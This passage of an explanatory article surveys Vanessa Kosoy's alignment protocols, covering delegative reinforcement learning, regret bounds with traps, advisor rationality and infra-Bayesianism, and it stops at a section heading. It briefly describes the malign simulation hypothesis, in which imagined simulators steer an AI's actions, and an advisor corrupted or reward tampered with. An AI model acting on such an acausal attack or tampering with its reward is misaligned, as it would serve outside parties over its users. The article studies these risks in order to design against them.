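# Delegation and value learning in Vanessa Kosoy's alignment protocols: from delegative inverse reinforcement learning to superimitation

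## The learning-theoretic agenda and why an agent might hand decisions to an advisor

Vanessa Kosoy is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial agents pursue what people actually want. Since 2017 she has proposed a series of alignment protocols, which are abstract designs for an AI that learns a person's values and acts on them. Each design comes with assumptions under which someone might prove that it works. In the earliest protocols, the AI can hand a decision to a human advisor and watch what the advisor does. This step, called delegation, gave those protocols their name but has almost disappeared from the latest one. In that protocol, the AI looks for a human inside its own model of the world, works out what that human is trying to achieve, and pursues the same goal more ably.

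All the protocols belong to one research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, which Kosoy first described in 2018. Its vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act in an unknown environment and collect reward.

### What the agenda seeks

The agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) compares the role of such a theory to that of theory in cryptography. With it, a researcher could write down a model of an AI design and prove, or at least conjecture on strong grounds, that the design is aligned. The proof's assumptions would still be open to doubt, as they are in cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone whose password is their birthday. Still, Kosoy much prefers checking a list of explicit assumptions to trusting a chain of heuristic steps,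 any of which might hide an error. She also doubts that experiments alone are enough, because without a theory it is hard to know how results from one system carry over to another scale, architecture or domain.

The starting point is AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed and that no computer can run. AIXI begins with a prior, which assigns a weight to each hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions. Every computer program that could generate its observations counts as a hypothesis, and longer programs get smaller weights (a formal version of Occam's razor). AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility under the current weights.

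Kosoy organises much of the agenda around what AIXI lacks. AIXI is uncomputable, and it has other gaps that matter more directly for values. Its utility depends only on its own observations, whereas a person can care how many people have malaria without ever meeting them. AIXI is also a model of a perfect agent, so it gives no method for inferring what an imperfect agent, such as a human, wants. Finally, AIXI is a cartesian agent, meaning that its hypotheses all have the form "if I do this, I will see that", as if it sat outside the world.

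The motivation for delegation is that AIXI lacks a guarantee. It does as well as possible on average over its prior, but it can still do terribly in the actual world.

### Regret and traps

Some definitions make this precise. An environment is a rule that takes the history so far and the agent's next action and returns probabilities for what the agent observes next. A policy is the agent's half of the exchange, a rule from histories to actions, possibly with some randomness. At each step the agent collects a reward r between 0 and 1. To add up rewards over an endless future, the theory uses a time discount γ, a number a little below 1, and defines the agent's utility as

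U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The factor in front keeps U between 0 and 1. The agent plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about a hundred steps, and the horizon grows as γ approaches 1.

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected utility averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Regret is a stricter test because it applies to a single environment. It is the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve there minus what the agent's policy achieves, so it measures how much worse the agent does than one that knew the true environment from the start. A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, brings the regret to zero in every member of the class as γ approaches 1. The idea is that early mistakes matter little to a far-sighted agent, because the time it spends learning is a vanishing share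 of its future.

That reasoning fails when a mistake is permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and it has two actions, A and B. In World 1, B keeps the agent in that state, while A sends it to a second state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. In World 2, the effects of A and B are swapped. The second state is a trap, meaning a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes.

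Let p be the probability that the agent's first action is A. In World 1 its regret is at least pγ, because taking A there loses all reward after the first step. In World 2 its regret is at least (1 − p)γ. These bounds add up to γ, so the regret is at least γ/2 in at least one of the worlds. As γ approaches 1, this lower bound rises towards one half, whereas the regret should fall to zero. A better learning algorithm cannot help, because the agent has no evidence before its first action. AIXI's prior contains both worlds and endless variations on them, so AIXI has no regret bound over its full class of hypotheses.

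Learning theorists usually avoid the problem of traps. Some assume that the environment has none. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or calculate regret so that entering a trap in an earlier episode no longer counts. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good episodic guarantees for broad enough classes of environment end up entering every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. That is tolerable in a simulator but not when flying a spaceship or performing surgery, at least where no simulator captures the details that matter.

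Extreme caution also fails. A Bayesian agent that gives enough weight to the hypothesis that raising its left arm leads to disaster will never raise it, and so will never learn that doing so is harmless. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia". Waiting is not always safe either. If the two-world example also has a one-minute timer that springs the trap when it expires, the agent has to act without knowing which world it is in. Once traps are allowed, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in general, even with a small number of simple deterministic hypotheses.

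### What an advisor adds

The agent in the two-world example lacks one fact, and for many tasks a person already knows such facts. Kosoy prefers a procedure that keeps a human in the loop over trying to write all these facts down in advance, because human knowledge is complex and partly intuitive.

Besides taking A or B, the agent can also delegate. The advisor then chooses A or B, the choice affects the world just as if the agent had made it, and the agent sees both the choice and what follows. Suppose the agent can count on the advisor never to enter a trap. Then delegating once is enough for the agent to learn which world it is in. If the advisor picks B, the agent learns that B is safe and that it is in World 1, so it can act alone from then on.

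Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane". In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some small number ε. This requires little skill. Where there are no traps, an advisor who picks uniformly at random among ten actions is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1, and an agent that always delegated to that advisor would do badly forever. The agent therefore has to learn to act better than its advisor. The condition on traps is absolute, and one possible lapse in one state violates it. Real people don't meet that standard, so it matters how far later versions can relax it.

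Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to the current weights, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent therefore delegates when the hypotheses differ about what the advisor might do, and watching the advisor then helps to tell them apart. The algorithm discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, so these differences eventually disappear.

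Kosoy's theorem covers a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. In each, the environment is a Markov decision process (a world with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the present state and action) and the advisor is ε-sane. For every γ close enough to 1, there is a policy whose regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), whichever hypothesis is true. With high probability, the policy delegates on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. If the horizon becomes ten thousand times longer, the bound on regret shrinks by a factor of ten and the number of delegations grows by a factor of ten, so the advisor's share of decisions falls towards zero as the horizon grows. To Kosoy's knowledge, nobody had proved a regret bound for such a setting before.

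The bound is a proof of possibility, but it is far from a usable guarantee. Its constant grows at least as fast as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With a thousand hypotheses and every other factor set to 1, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds 10^18 steps. The designer must also fix the time discount in advance. More importantly, all the hypotheses share one reward function, which the agent already knows, so the theorem covers avoiding traps but not learning what a human values.

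Kosoy left some related results out of the paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she was a research associate, describes them in *New paper* (2019). Under certain assumptions, a delegating agent never lets anything, including the advisor, tamper with its reward or the advice it receives. In another variant, the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not have handled alone. MIRI conceded that the models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions" and presented them as a first step towards human-in-the-loop systems with provable safety.

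### Wrong goals and wrong models of the world

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy defines an AI as aligned when it maximises the expected utility of its user, the person whose values it is meant to serve, as calculated from the user's own beliefs. This requires getting both the utility function right (axiological alignment) and the beliefs right (epistemic alignment), because an AI that has learned someone's values perfectly can still do them serious harm if it is badly mistaken about the world.

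In Kosoy's approach, a powerful AI starts from the beliefs of a less well-informed user. It then gathers far more evidence, so it will end up knowing more than the user, by a route the user would endorse. An AI that started from very different beliefs might settle on a hypothesis the user would have dismissed.

The example that worries Kosoy most is the malign simulation hypothesis, which goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A cartesian AI with a prior like AIXI's would consider the hypothesis that all its observations come from a simulation, run by someone who wants to steer its behaviour. The imagined simulators copy the real world faithfully for as long as it suits them, so up to that point no observation favours the truth over this hypothesis. Then, under this hypothesis, everything comes to depend on doing what the simulators want. If the AI gives the hypothesis enough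 weight, it does what they want, but because it is actually in the real world, its actions have real consequences. Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because the simulators influence the AI only through its reasoning about them.

Such a strange idea could carry much weight because the hypotheses are cartesian. The laws of physics may be short, but a cartesian agent needs a description of its own inputs, and Kosoy remarks that physics rewritten as the colours of points on somebody's retina would be horribly complicated. The true theory therefore loses its advantage of simplicity. A simulation built around the agent already specifies the agent's viewpoint, so it avoids this complication. The more influential the agent, the more reason anyone would have to simulate it, so a powerful AI would take such hypotheses more seriously than its user does. More data about the user's values would not help,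 because the error is in the AI's beliefs about where it is. Kosoy proposes to fix this with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which hypotheses describe the universe without giving the agent a special place.

### Infra-Bayesianism in one example

The delegation theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and that all of them start with equal weight. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the first assumption holds. It hardly ever holds for an AI in the real world, because the world contains the AI itself, along with people and other machines, and is too complex for any hypothesis the AI could compute with.

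*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives a simple example of what then goes wrong. A Bayesian agent assumes that it is watching independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias. In fact the results come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of every run, however many it has seen, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear at all in the next run.

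Kosoy and Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) set out infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) as a response to this problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution of a Bayesian hypothesis, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. For a single yes-or-no event, the set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

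A bet shows how an infra-Bayesian player differs from a Bayesian one. Omega, a very good predictor, asks the player one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. The player may answer or decline; a right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian player who assumes that Omega's choice of question is independent of his answers expects to win 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 per round, so he plays. But Omega foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. He is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of about $0.48 per round. An infra-Bayesian player makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Her hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which each question has even odds. For any answers she might give, this set includes a distribution in which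 Omega asks a question she will get wrong whenever there is one. Her worst-case expected value is therefore negative if she plays and zero if she declines, so she declines.

This sounds like a recipe for the paralysis described earlier, and it would be if the agent assumed the worst about everything. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy explained that an infra-Bayesian agent still has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. The pessimism applies only inside each one:

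value of a policy = the sum, over hypotheses, of (weight of the hypothesis) × (lowest expected utility in its set)

A hypothesis can therefore cover one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. For example, an agent observing an endless string of bits might consider the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero, which leaves the odd-numbered bits unspecified. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can learn and exploit it, even if no computer could predict the odd-numbered bits.

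Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of traps. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory "has a good model of what agents ..." when traps are possible. An advisor can tell an agent which of two buttons is fatal, which the agent cannot learn by planning for the worst. Infra-Bayesianism and delegation therefore address separate difficulties.

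Infra-Bayesianism is only one part of the learning-theoretic agenda, but people often treat the two as the same thing, and Kosoy wrote her 2023 overview partly to correct that. The agenda also covers limits on computing power, the theory of regret, utility functions over things an agent never observes, and ways of telling which systems are agents. The first delegative protocols came before infra-Bayesianism and use ordinary Bayesian priors.

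### The main protocols by date

- **2017:** Delegative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent does not know the reward and infers it from what the advisor does when the agent delegates.
- **2019:** Delegative reinforcement learning, the paper discussed above, with a known reward and a bound on regret in the presence of traps.
- **2022:** PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI searches its model of the world for agents who could have prevented it from existing, picks out the user among them and helps that user. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explained at length that April to Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.
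- **2023:** Physicalist Superimitation, the successor to PreDCA, which Kosoy later renamed Computational Superimitation. The AI infers the user's goals and pursues them better than the user can.

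## Delegative inverse reinforcement learning: inferring values from an advisor's actions

The 2019 regret bound covers an agent that already knows its reward function. Kosoy's earliest protocol, described in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), addresses the harder case in which the agent must learn both its environment and its reward function, working beside an advisor who knows both.

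Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour. In the delegative version (DIRL), the agent chooses when to delegate to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It never sees a reward, so it learns about the advisor's goals only from the steps it delegates.

### An extra action that means "delegate"

Delegation works as it does in the 2019 paper. Kosoy adds a delegation action, ⊥, to a finite set of ordinary actions. The advisor acts only when the agent takes ⊥.

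Kosoy calls an environment together with a reward function a universe. The reward function gives a number between 0 and 1 for every possible history of actions and observations. Each of the agent's hypotheses pairs a universe with a policy for the advisor, which lets the agent learn a reward it cannot see. Two hypotheses may include the same environment, but if the advisor wants tea under one and coffee under the other, they predict different choices by the advisor.

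In DIRL, the environment's response can depend on the entire history, whereas the 2019 theorem requires a Markov decision process. Kosoy knew of a similar setting in work by Clouse from 1997, but found few theoretical results, and almost all the research dealt with Markov decision processes.

The mathematics is easier to follow with the horizon written as t. A reward n steps ahead has weight e^(−n/t), so γ = e^(−1/t), and the agent plans roughly t steps ahead. As before, Kosoy rescales utility to lie between 0 and 1.

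### The relation to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

DIRL is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game between a human and a robot. Both act at every step, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which the human learns at the start and the robot does not. The game becomes DIRL if the human's action takes effect only when the robot has chosen to delegate.

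Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for the best pair of policies in a world whose workings both players understand. They proved that finding this pair reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with partial information, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. Kosoy instead makes an assumption about how the human behaves, and asks what the robot can guarantee when it does not know how the world works and some mistakes are permanent.

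The difference matters because a cooperative human has a reason to teach. In an example from the 2016 paper, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. The human's best immediate choice is two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects people to maximise their immediate reward would take this as evidence of a strong taste for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gets 0.02 less from the first step but 4.1 more from the robot's.

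In simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations designed to teach left the robot with less regret than demonstrations that maximised reward. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach. Such teaching can violate DIRL's assumption that the advisor's most likely action is always the one with the best consequences, leaving aside what the agent might learn from it. An advisor who wants to help may choose a worse action because it gives the agent more information about the advisor's values.

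### How rational the advisor must be

Let V be the highest utility that anyone could still expect from the present moment, and let Q(a) be the highest that remains possible after taking action a now. The loss from action a is then L(a) = V − Q(a), which is zero for an optimal action. Kosoy calls an advisor strictly β-rational if, in every situation and for every action a,

probability of a ≤ e^(−β·L(a)) × probability of the likeliest action

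The most likely action must therefore be optimal, because if it had a positive loss, the inequality would make it less likely than itself, which is impossible. Every other action becomes exponentially less likely as its loss grows, and a larger β makes the advisor more reliable.

Because L(a) measures loss as a share of the whole future, the condition allows the advisor to act almost at random in small matters but requires near-perfect avoidance of traps. Wasting one step loses about 1/t of the future, while entering a trap may lose half of it or more. With a horizon of a million steps and a β of 100,000, an action that wastes one step can still be e^(−0.1), or about 90%, as likely as the best action. An action that forfeits half of the future can be at most e^(−50,000) times as likely, which is practically never.

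The theorem concerns a finite or countably infinite list of universes, each paired with an advisor who is β-rational in that universe. Kosoy proved that if β grows faster than t^(2/3), the list is learnable, so regret can vanish in every universe on it.

Some fairly noisy advisors satisfy the theorem's assumption about the advisor. Suppose that rewards depend only on the latest action and observation, and that the advisor is a "soft maximiser", which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's expected next reward. One unit of next reward is about 1/t of total utility, so this advisor's β is proportional to t, which is well above the theorem's requirement. Kosoy nevertheless described this assumption as unrealistically strong.

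She also proved that if any family of policies learns a countable list, a Bayes-optimal agent learns it too, as long as its prior gives some weight to every item on the list. A designer therefore would not have to use the algorithm in her proof. The prior affects how fast the agent learns but not whether it succeeds in the limit, so Kosoy believed DIRL offers some protection against acausal attacks. She did not prove how much protection it offers, and she left for later work the question of how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior.

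### When the agent delegates

The algorithm in the proof handles a finite list of N hypotheses, as follows.

1. Give every hypothesis the same weight, 1/N.
2. After each observation, update the weights by Bayes' rule. Drop any hypothesis whose weight is no longer above t^(−1/3), and rescale the others so that they add up to 1.
3. For each action, average its loss over the surviving hypotheses, using the current weights.
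4. If the lowest average loss is below t^(−1/3)/β, take that action. Otherwise, delegate.

With a horizon of a million steps, the cut-off weight in step 2 is 1%. The horizon has to exceed N³, because otherwise the starting weights would already be too low.

Every surviving hypothesis has a weight above t^(−1/3), so if the average loss from an action is below t^(−1/3)/β, the loss under each of them is below 1/β. The agent therefore acts alone only when some action is nearly optimal whichever surviving hypothesis is true. It might have dropped the true hypothesis by then, but the chance of this, averaged over the list, is at most (N − 1)·t^(−1/3).

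When the list of hypotheses is infinite, Kosoy's agent considers more of them as the horizon grows. Its regret still tends to zero in each universe, but the theorem gives no single rate for all universes.

### Why the number of delegations is limited

When the agent delegates, every action has a substantial average loss, so the surviving hypotheses must predict different behaviour from the advisor. If they all predicted the same behaviour, the advisor's most likely action would be the same under each of them. Every hypothesis includes a β-rational advisor, so that action would be optimal under each. Its average loss would then be zero, and the agent would take it instead of delegating. The advisor's choice is therefore evidence about which hypothesis is true whenever the agent delegates.

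Kosoy's proof quantifies this evidence using entropy, a measure of the agent's uncertainty. Entropy starts at ln N, when all N hypotheses are equally likely, and cannot fall below zero. If every action has an average loss of at least ε, each delegation lowers the expected entropy by at least a constant times (βε)², divided by the square of the number of actions. With ε = t^(−1/3)/β, this is a constant times t^(−2/3). Since entropy can fall by at most ln N in total, the expected number of delegations is at most a constant times t^(2/3).

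The square appears because the number of observations needed to detect a small difference in probability grows with the inverse square of that difference, as when testing a slightly biased coin. At a horizon of a million steps, βε is 0.01, so the hypotheses may differ by only about one percentage point in the probability they assign to some advisor action. Detecting this takes on the order of 1/0.01², or ten thousand, observations, which equals t^(2/3) for t = 1,000,000. Ten thousand delegations are 1% of the horizon, and at a billion steps the share falls to 0.1%.

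### Where the exponent two-thirds comes from

A commenter on Kosoy's post explained the requirement on β by balancing two sources of loss. The commenter assumed the agent acts alone when the average loss is below t^(−1/x)/β, with x still to be chosen.

Over about t steps of acting alone, the losses add up to at most t × t^(−1/x)/β = t^(1−1/x)/β. Delegating costs something too, because the advisor makes mistakes. By the entropy argument, the agent delegates about t^(2/x) times, and the β-rational advisor loses about 1/β each time, which makes t^(2/x)/β in total. A strict threshold (small x) reduces the losses from acting alone but makes the agent delegate more often. With a horizon of a million steps and constant factors left out, the costs are:

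| Threshold for acting alone | Cost of acting alone | Cost of delegating |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2)/β | 1,000/β | 1,000,000/β |
| t^(−1/3)/β | 10,000/β | 10,000/β |
| t^(−1/4)/β | 31,600/β | 1,000/β |

The larger of the two regret terms is smallest when they are equal, which requires 1 − 1/x = 2/x, so x = 3. Both terms are then t^(2/3)/β, so the regret vanishes only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

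Researchers in online learning usually count total lost reward instead of rescaling it. In those terms, Kosoy later gave the bound as O(n^(2/3)), meaning the loss over n steps grows no faster than n^(2/3). This bound corresponds to an advisor whose β is proportional to the horizon, like the soft maximiser.

### Tea, coffee and a fire

Kosoy used a world with three actions to answer questions about the theorem. In a simplified version that can be solved by hand, a machine has three buttons. One makes tea, one makes coffee and one burns down the building, after which every reward is 0. The agent knows what each button does but not which drink the advisor likes. Under one hypothesis, each cup of tea earns a reward of 1 and each cup of coffee earns 0. Under the other, these rewards are swapped.

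Suppose the horizon is a million steps. The agent never presses the fire button, since doing so has a loss of about 1 under both hypotheses. Making the wrong drink once has a loss of 0.000001, so at the start each drink has an average loss of 0.0000005. Whether the agent delegates depends on whether this average is above or below the threshold, 0.01/β.

If β is 100,000, the threshold is 0.0000001 and the agent delegates. Suppose that the advisor makes as many mistakes as this β permits and so picks the preferred drink only 52.5% of the time. Each cup that the advisor chooses shifts the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of about 1.105. The agent starts to act alone once the less likely hypothesis has a weight below 10%, which happens when one drink is 22 cups ahead. From then on it makes that drink forever, because its own choices teach it nothing about a reward it cannot see. Repeating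 the calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | How often the advisor picks the preferred drink | Average number of delegations | Chance that the agent settles on the wrong drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50.2% | 0 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 52.5% | about 350 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 73% | about 11 | 0.7% |

In the top row β equals t^(2/3), and the threshold is so loose that the agent never delegates, which is why β must grow faster than t^(2/3). In the other rows the agent does much better than its advisor, with a utility of about 0.9 or 0.99 compared with 0.525 or 0.73 from always delegating.

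In Kosoy's full version, the agent does not know which button does what, so there are six hypotheses. Each button has a one-in-three chance of being the trap, which is far too risky, so the agent delegates to the advisor. As soon as the advisor presses a button, the hypotheses in which that button is the trap become almost impossible. Once the advisor has pressed two different buttons, the agent knows that the third is the trap and only has to work out, from the same presses, which of the other two the advisor prefers.

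The general bounds are much looser than these figures. The ten thousand delegations calculated earlier leave out a constant factor of about 125. With that factor included, the proof's bound for three actions, two hypotheses and a horizon of a million steps is about 1.25 million delegations, which is more than the number of steps. The bound on average regret is informative only when it is below 1, which, with β equal to t, happens only beyond about 2.7 million steps.

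### An advisor who only has beliefs

The analysis so far assumes that the advisor knows the true environment, which no human does. Kosoy argues that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without it the agent faces the same problem as in the two-world example and must take its first action before it has any evidence. People's existing knowledge therefore limits what any agent can guarantee.

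A corollary of the theorem replaces the advisor's knowledge with beliefs. The advisor assigns a probability to each environment and is β-rational with respect to that mixture. The agent's prior must treat these beliefs as calibrated, so if the advisor gives an environment a probability of 30%, the prior conditional on those beliefs also gives it 30%. A Bayes-optimal agent with such a prior approaches the highest expected utility possible according to the advisor's beliefs.

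Suppose someone has to press A or B, one of which is fatal, and the advisor is 90% sure it is A. The advisor presses B, and the agent learns to do the same. If the advisor is wrong, the agent falls into the trap, but the corollary still holds, because B had an expected utility of 0.9 under the advisor's beliefs and A only 0.1.

Kosoy calls this "arguably the best we can expect". She reasons that a designer deciding whether to run the AI can judge only by their own beliefs. If running it is the designer's best strategy, the AI should act almost optimally according to those beliefs. However, the agent inherits the advisor's mistakes as well as their knowledge, so an overconfident advisor may lead it into a trap that a less confident one would have avoided.

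A further corollary shows that if the environments the advisor considers possible form a learnable class, the agent approaches the true optimum in each of them, not just the best average according to the advisor.

### When the advisor becomes corrupt

An advisor may become unreliable because someone sabotages the channel to the agent, or manipulates or replaces the advisor. The theorem allows for such corruption if it is avoidable. This means that some policy achieves nearly the best possible utility and, with a probability that tends to 1, prevents corruption for a time that grows faster than the horizon. Before corruption occurs, the advisor must be extremely averse to it, acting as if the agent would do its worst afterwards. Kosoy conceded that this is generally too strong a requirement, since by the time of corruption the agent might know enough to detect it and continue without the advisor.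 *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, her follow-up from November 2017, replaces this condition. It derives an apparent loss for each action from how rarely the advisor takes it, and requires that, in the limit, the apparent losses along any course of action add up to at least the true ones. The advisor may then behave arbitrarily in states that the agent can reach only through an action the advisor would never take. The new condition also covers partial corruption, if the advisor was averse enough to the steps that led to it. The regret bound gains only a term that vanishes as the horizon grows.

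A commenter objected that the original definition of an avoidable event admits trivial cases. The commenter argued that being hit in the face by a brick before round 3 would count as avoidable even for an agent certain to be hit in round 2, because avoiding the brick for a single round would satisfy the definition. This reading lets the period of avoidance stay constant as the horizon grows. The definition as it stands requires the period to grow faster than the horizon, so a policy that gets hit in round 2 fails the test.

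### Can an imperfect advisor keep the agent out of traps?

Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, raised a more serious problem in the comments. A soft maximiser gives every action some probability, including fatal ones, so an agent that delegates to such an advisor to avoid traps will sometimes end up in one anyway. An agent with a fixed chance p of being trapped loses about p·t over t steps, so its regret grows linearly, and Everitt could not see how this agent was guaranteed to attain most of the value.

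Kosoy replied that the chance is not fixed. Her theorem concerns a family with an agent and an advisor for each horizon, and the advisors become more careful as the horizon grows. In the three-button world, the probability that the advisor presses the fatal button falls faster than e^(−t^(2/3)). The chance p therefore shrinks towards zero, and p·t grows more slowly than t.

Everitt also wondered why the agent should ever act alone, if asking could save it from an infinitely bad outcome. Kosoy pointed out that her framework has no infinite losses, because utility lies between 0 and 1. The agent can lose at most 1 in a trap, so it can accept a small enough risk of falling into one. Always asking would lose a lot of utility, as the tea and coffee figures show. The proof also works with an explicit penalty for each delegation.

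These replies settle the mathematical question, but they rely on the advisor becoming more careful whenever the designer chooses a longer horizon, which real people don't do. Suppose a person picks the fatal action once in every million decisions. If the trap destroys nearly all future value, this person's β is at most about 14, since e^(−14) is roughly one in a million. At a horizon of a million steps, t^(2/3) is already 10,000. If the person keeps the same error rate and the agent delegates t^(2/3) times, the chance of disaster is 1% at a million steps and 63% at a billion. The theorem shows that an agent can turn very careful advice into nearly optimal behaviour, but it doesn't establish where such advice would come from.

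In 2018, alignment researcher Jessica Taylor questioned whether an advisor would stay sensible while working with an AI. The advisor might make sound choices when acting alone. But the AI might hand over control halfway through building a nuclear reactor, and the advisor might not understand reactors. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary explaining the reasons for each action. An advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of it, so an agent that imitates the advisor's caution would have to write one. Kosoy had no formal analysis of the idea at the time.

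DIRL assumes that the agent knows roughly how rational its advisor is. Mindermann and Armstrong concluded in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without this knowledge, observing someone's behaviour cannot determine what they want. Someone who keeps choosing tea may be choosing what they like, or consistently choosing what they dislike. DIRL avoids this ambiguity because the advisor is β-rational in every hypothesis. If real advisors depart from rationality in some other way, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will learn the right reward.

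### Safety over a whole lifetime

Two years later, Michael Cohen raised the same concern about small probabilities in a different form. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019), he argued that no agent that learns human values can be safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince the agent that everyone was better off dead, and cosmic rays could in principle flip exactly the bits in its memory needed to record that sequence. Cohen was willing to accept such a tiny risk, but he asked whether researchers could aim for anything stronger than safety in the long run.

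Kosoy answered that delegative reinforcement learning "is safe not just asymptotically". Her guarantees involve a limit in the horizon, but for any given horizon, regret counts every loss from the first step onwards. Safety that holds only after enough time has passed is much weaker, because the agent could do permanent damage before then. Her guarantees don't reach probability 1, so they don't contradict Cohen's literal claim, but they do offer the kind of stronger goal he was asking about.

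A reader then suggested that all the safety came from letting the AI do only what it had already seen a human do in the same state. Kosoy said this was not quite right. The agent uses its hypotheses to predict the advisor's behaviour, so it can generalise to states where it has never watched the advisor, though it needs more confidence as the horizon grows. If it had to watch the advisor in each state, the regret bound would depend on the number of states, whereas Kosoy's bound depends on the number of hypotheses.

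In the same exchange, she described how to weaken the requirement that the advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor's usual behaviour loses long-term value only slowly, then any policy that stays statistically close to it should also lose value slowly, and the agent could look for the best of these policies. To go beyond simple environments, she suggested assuming that the advisor, catastrophes aside, never strays so far from the best course that returning to it would take too long. A reader objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy thought the assumption could hold approximately, because most superficially reasonable actions have no irreversible consequences of great importance. Neither side offered evidence, and Kosoy presented these relaxations as directions for research.

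### What a less rational advisor costs

By October 2017, Kosoy had begun to replace the rational advisor with a "merely sane" one, a change that led to the 2019 paper. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she described this change as part of her general method of solving a simplified problem that keeps some of the core difficulty, then relaxing the assumptions one by one. Delegative reinforcement learning accordingly requires less of the human than DIRL does.

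On 30 November 2017, Kosoy published a counterexample showing that a sane advisor is not enough in arbitrary environments. The agent has three actions: a, b and "commit". It receives no reward until it commits. If it first commits after τ steps, it receives rewards for the next τ steps and none afterwards. There are two possible universes. The frequency of these rewards equals the fraction of a's among the actions before the commitment in one universe, and the fraction of b's in the other.

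An agent that always chooses the right letter and commits after 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 rewards. Each wrong letter reduces the total by only one, so a sane advisor may flip a fair coin between a and b until it is time to commit. The advisor and the environment then behave identically in both universes, so the agent learns which letter was right only after committing, when it is too late. The expected rewards in the two universes add up to no more than the best possible total in one of them, so in at least one universe the agent loses half the value or more.

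DIRL's advisor could not choose by flipping a fair coin in this case. A wrong letter has a positive loss, so the advisor must be at least slightly less likely to choose it than the right one, and over a long enough horizon the agent can detect the difference. DIRL's strong assumption thus makes it possible to prove a theorem for environments of any kind, while a sane advisor is enough for worlds with finitely many states. Kosoy believed she could extend the theory of sane advisors well beyond those worlds, though not to every environment.

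Even a perfectly careful advisor can demonstrate only the preferences they can satisfy. Kosoy gave the example of an offer to play chess against Garry Kasparov, with $100 for the winner. She would refuse, because she would almost certainly lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov would not know whether she refused because she expected to lose, did not want the money, or thought there was something wrong with playing chess. Judging whether an outcome is good is often much easier than bringing it about, but an agent that learns only from actions makes no use of the advisor's ability to judge.

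## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: finding agents and their goals inside a model of the world

Kosoy's later protocols replace the advisor's demonstrations with a search for the user inside the AI's own model of the world. To find the user, the AI has to determine which programs a possible world is running, including the one that the user's mind carries out, and which of those programs pursue goals. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposed a theory meant to answer both questions. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism.

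### Why a cartesian agent misjudges simplicity

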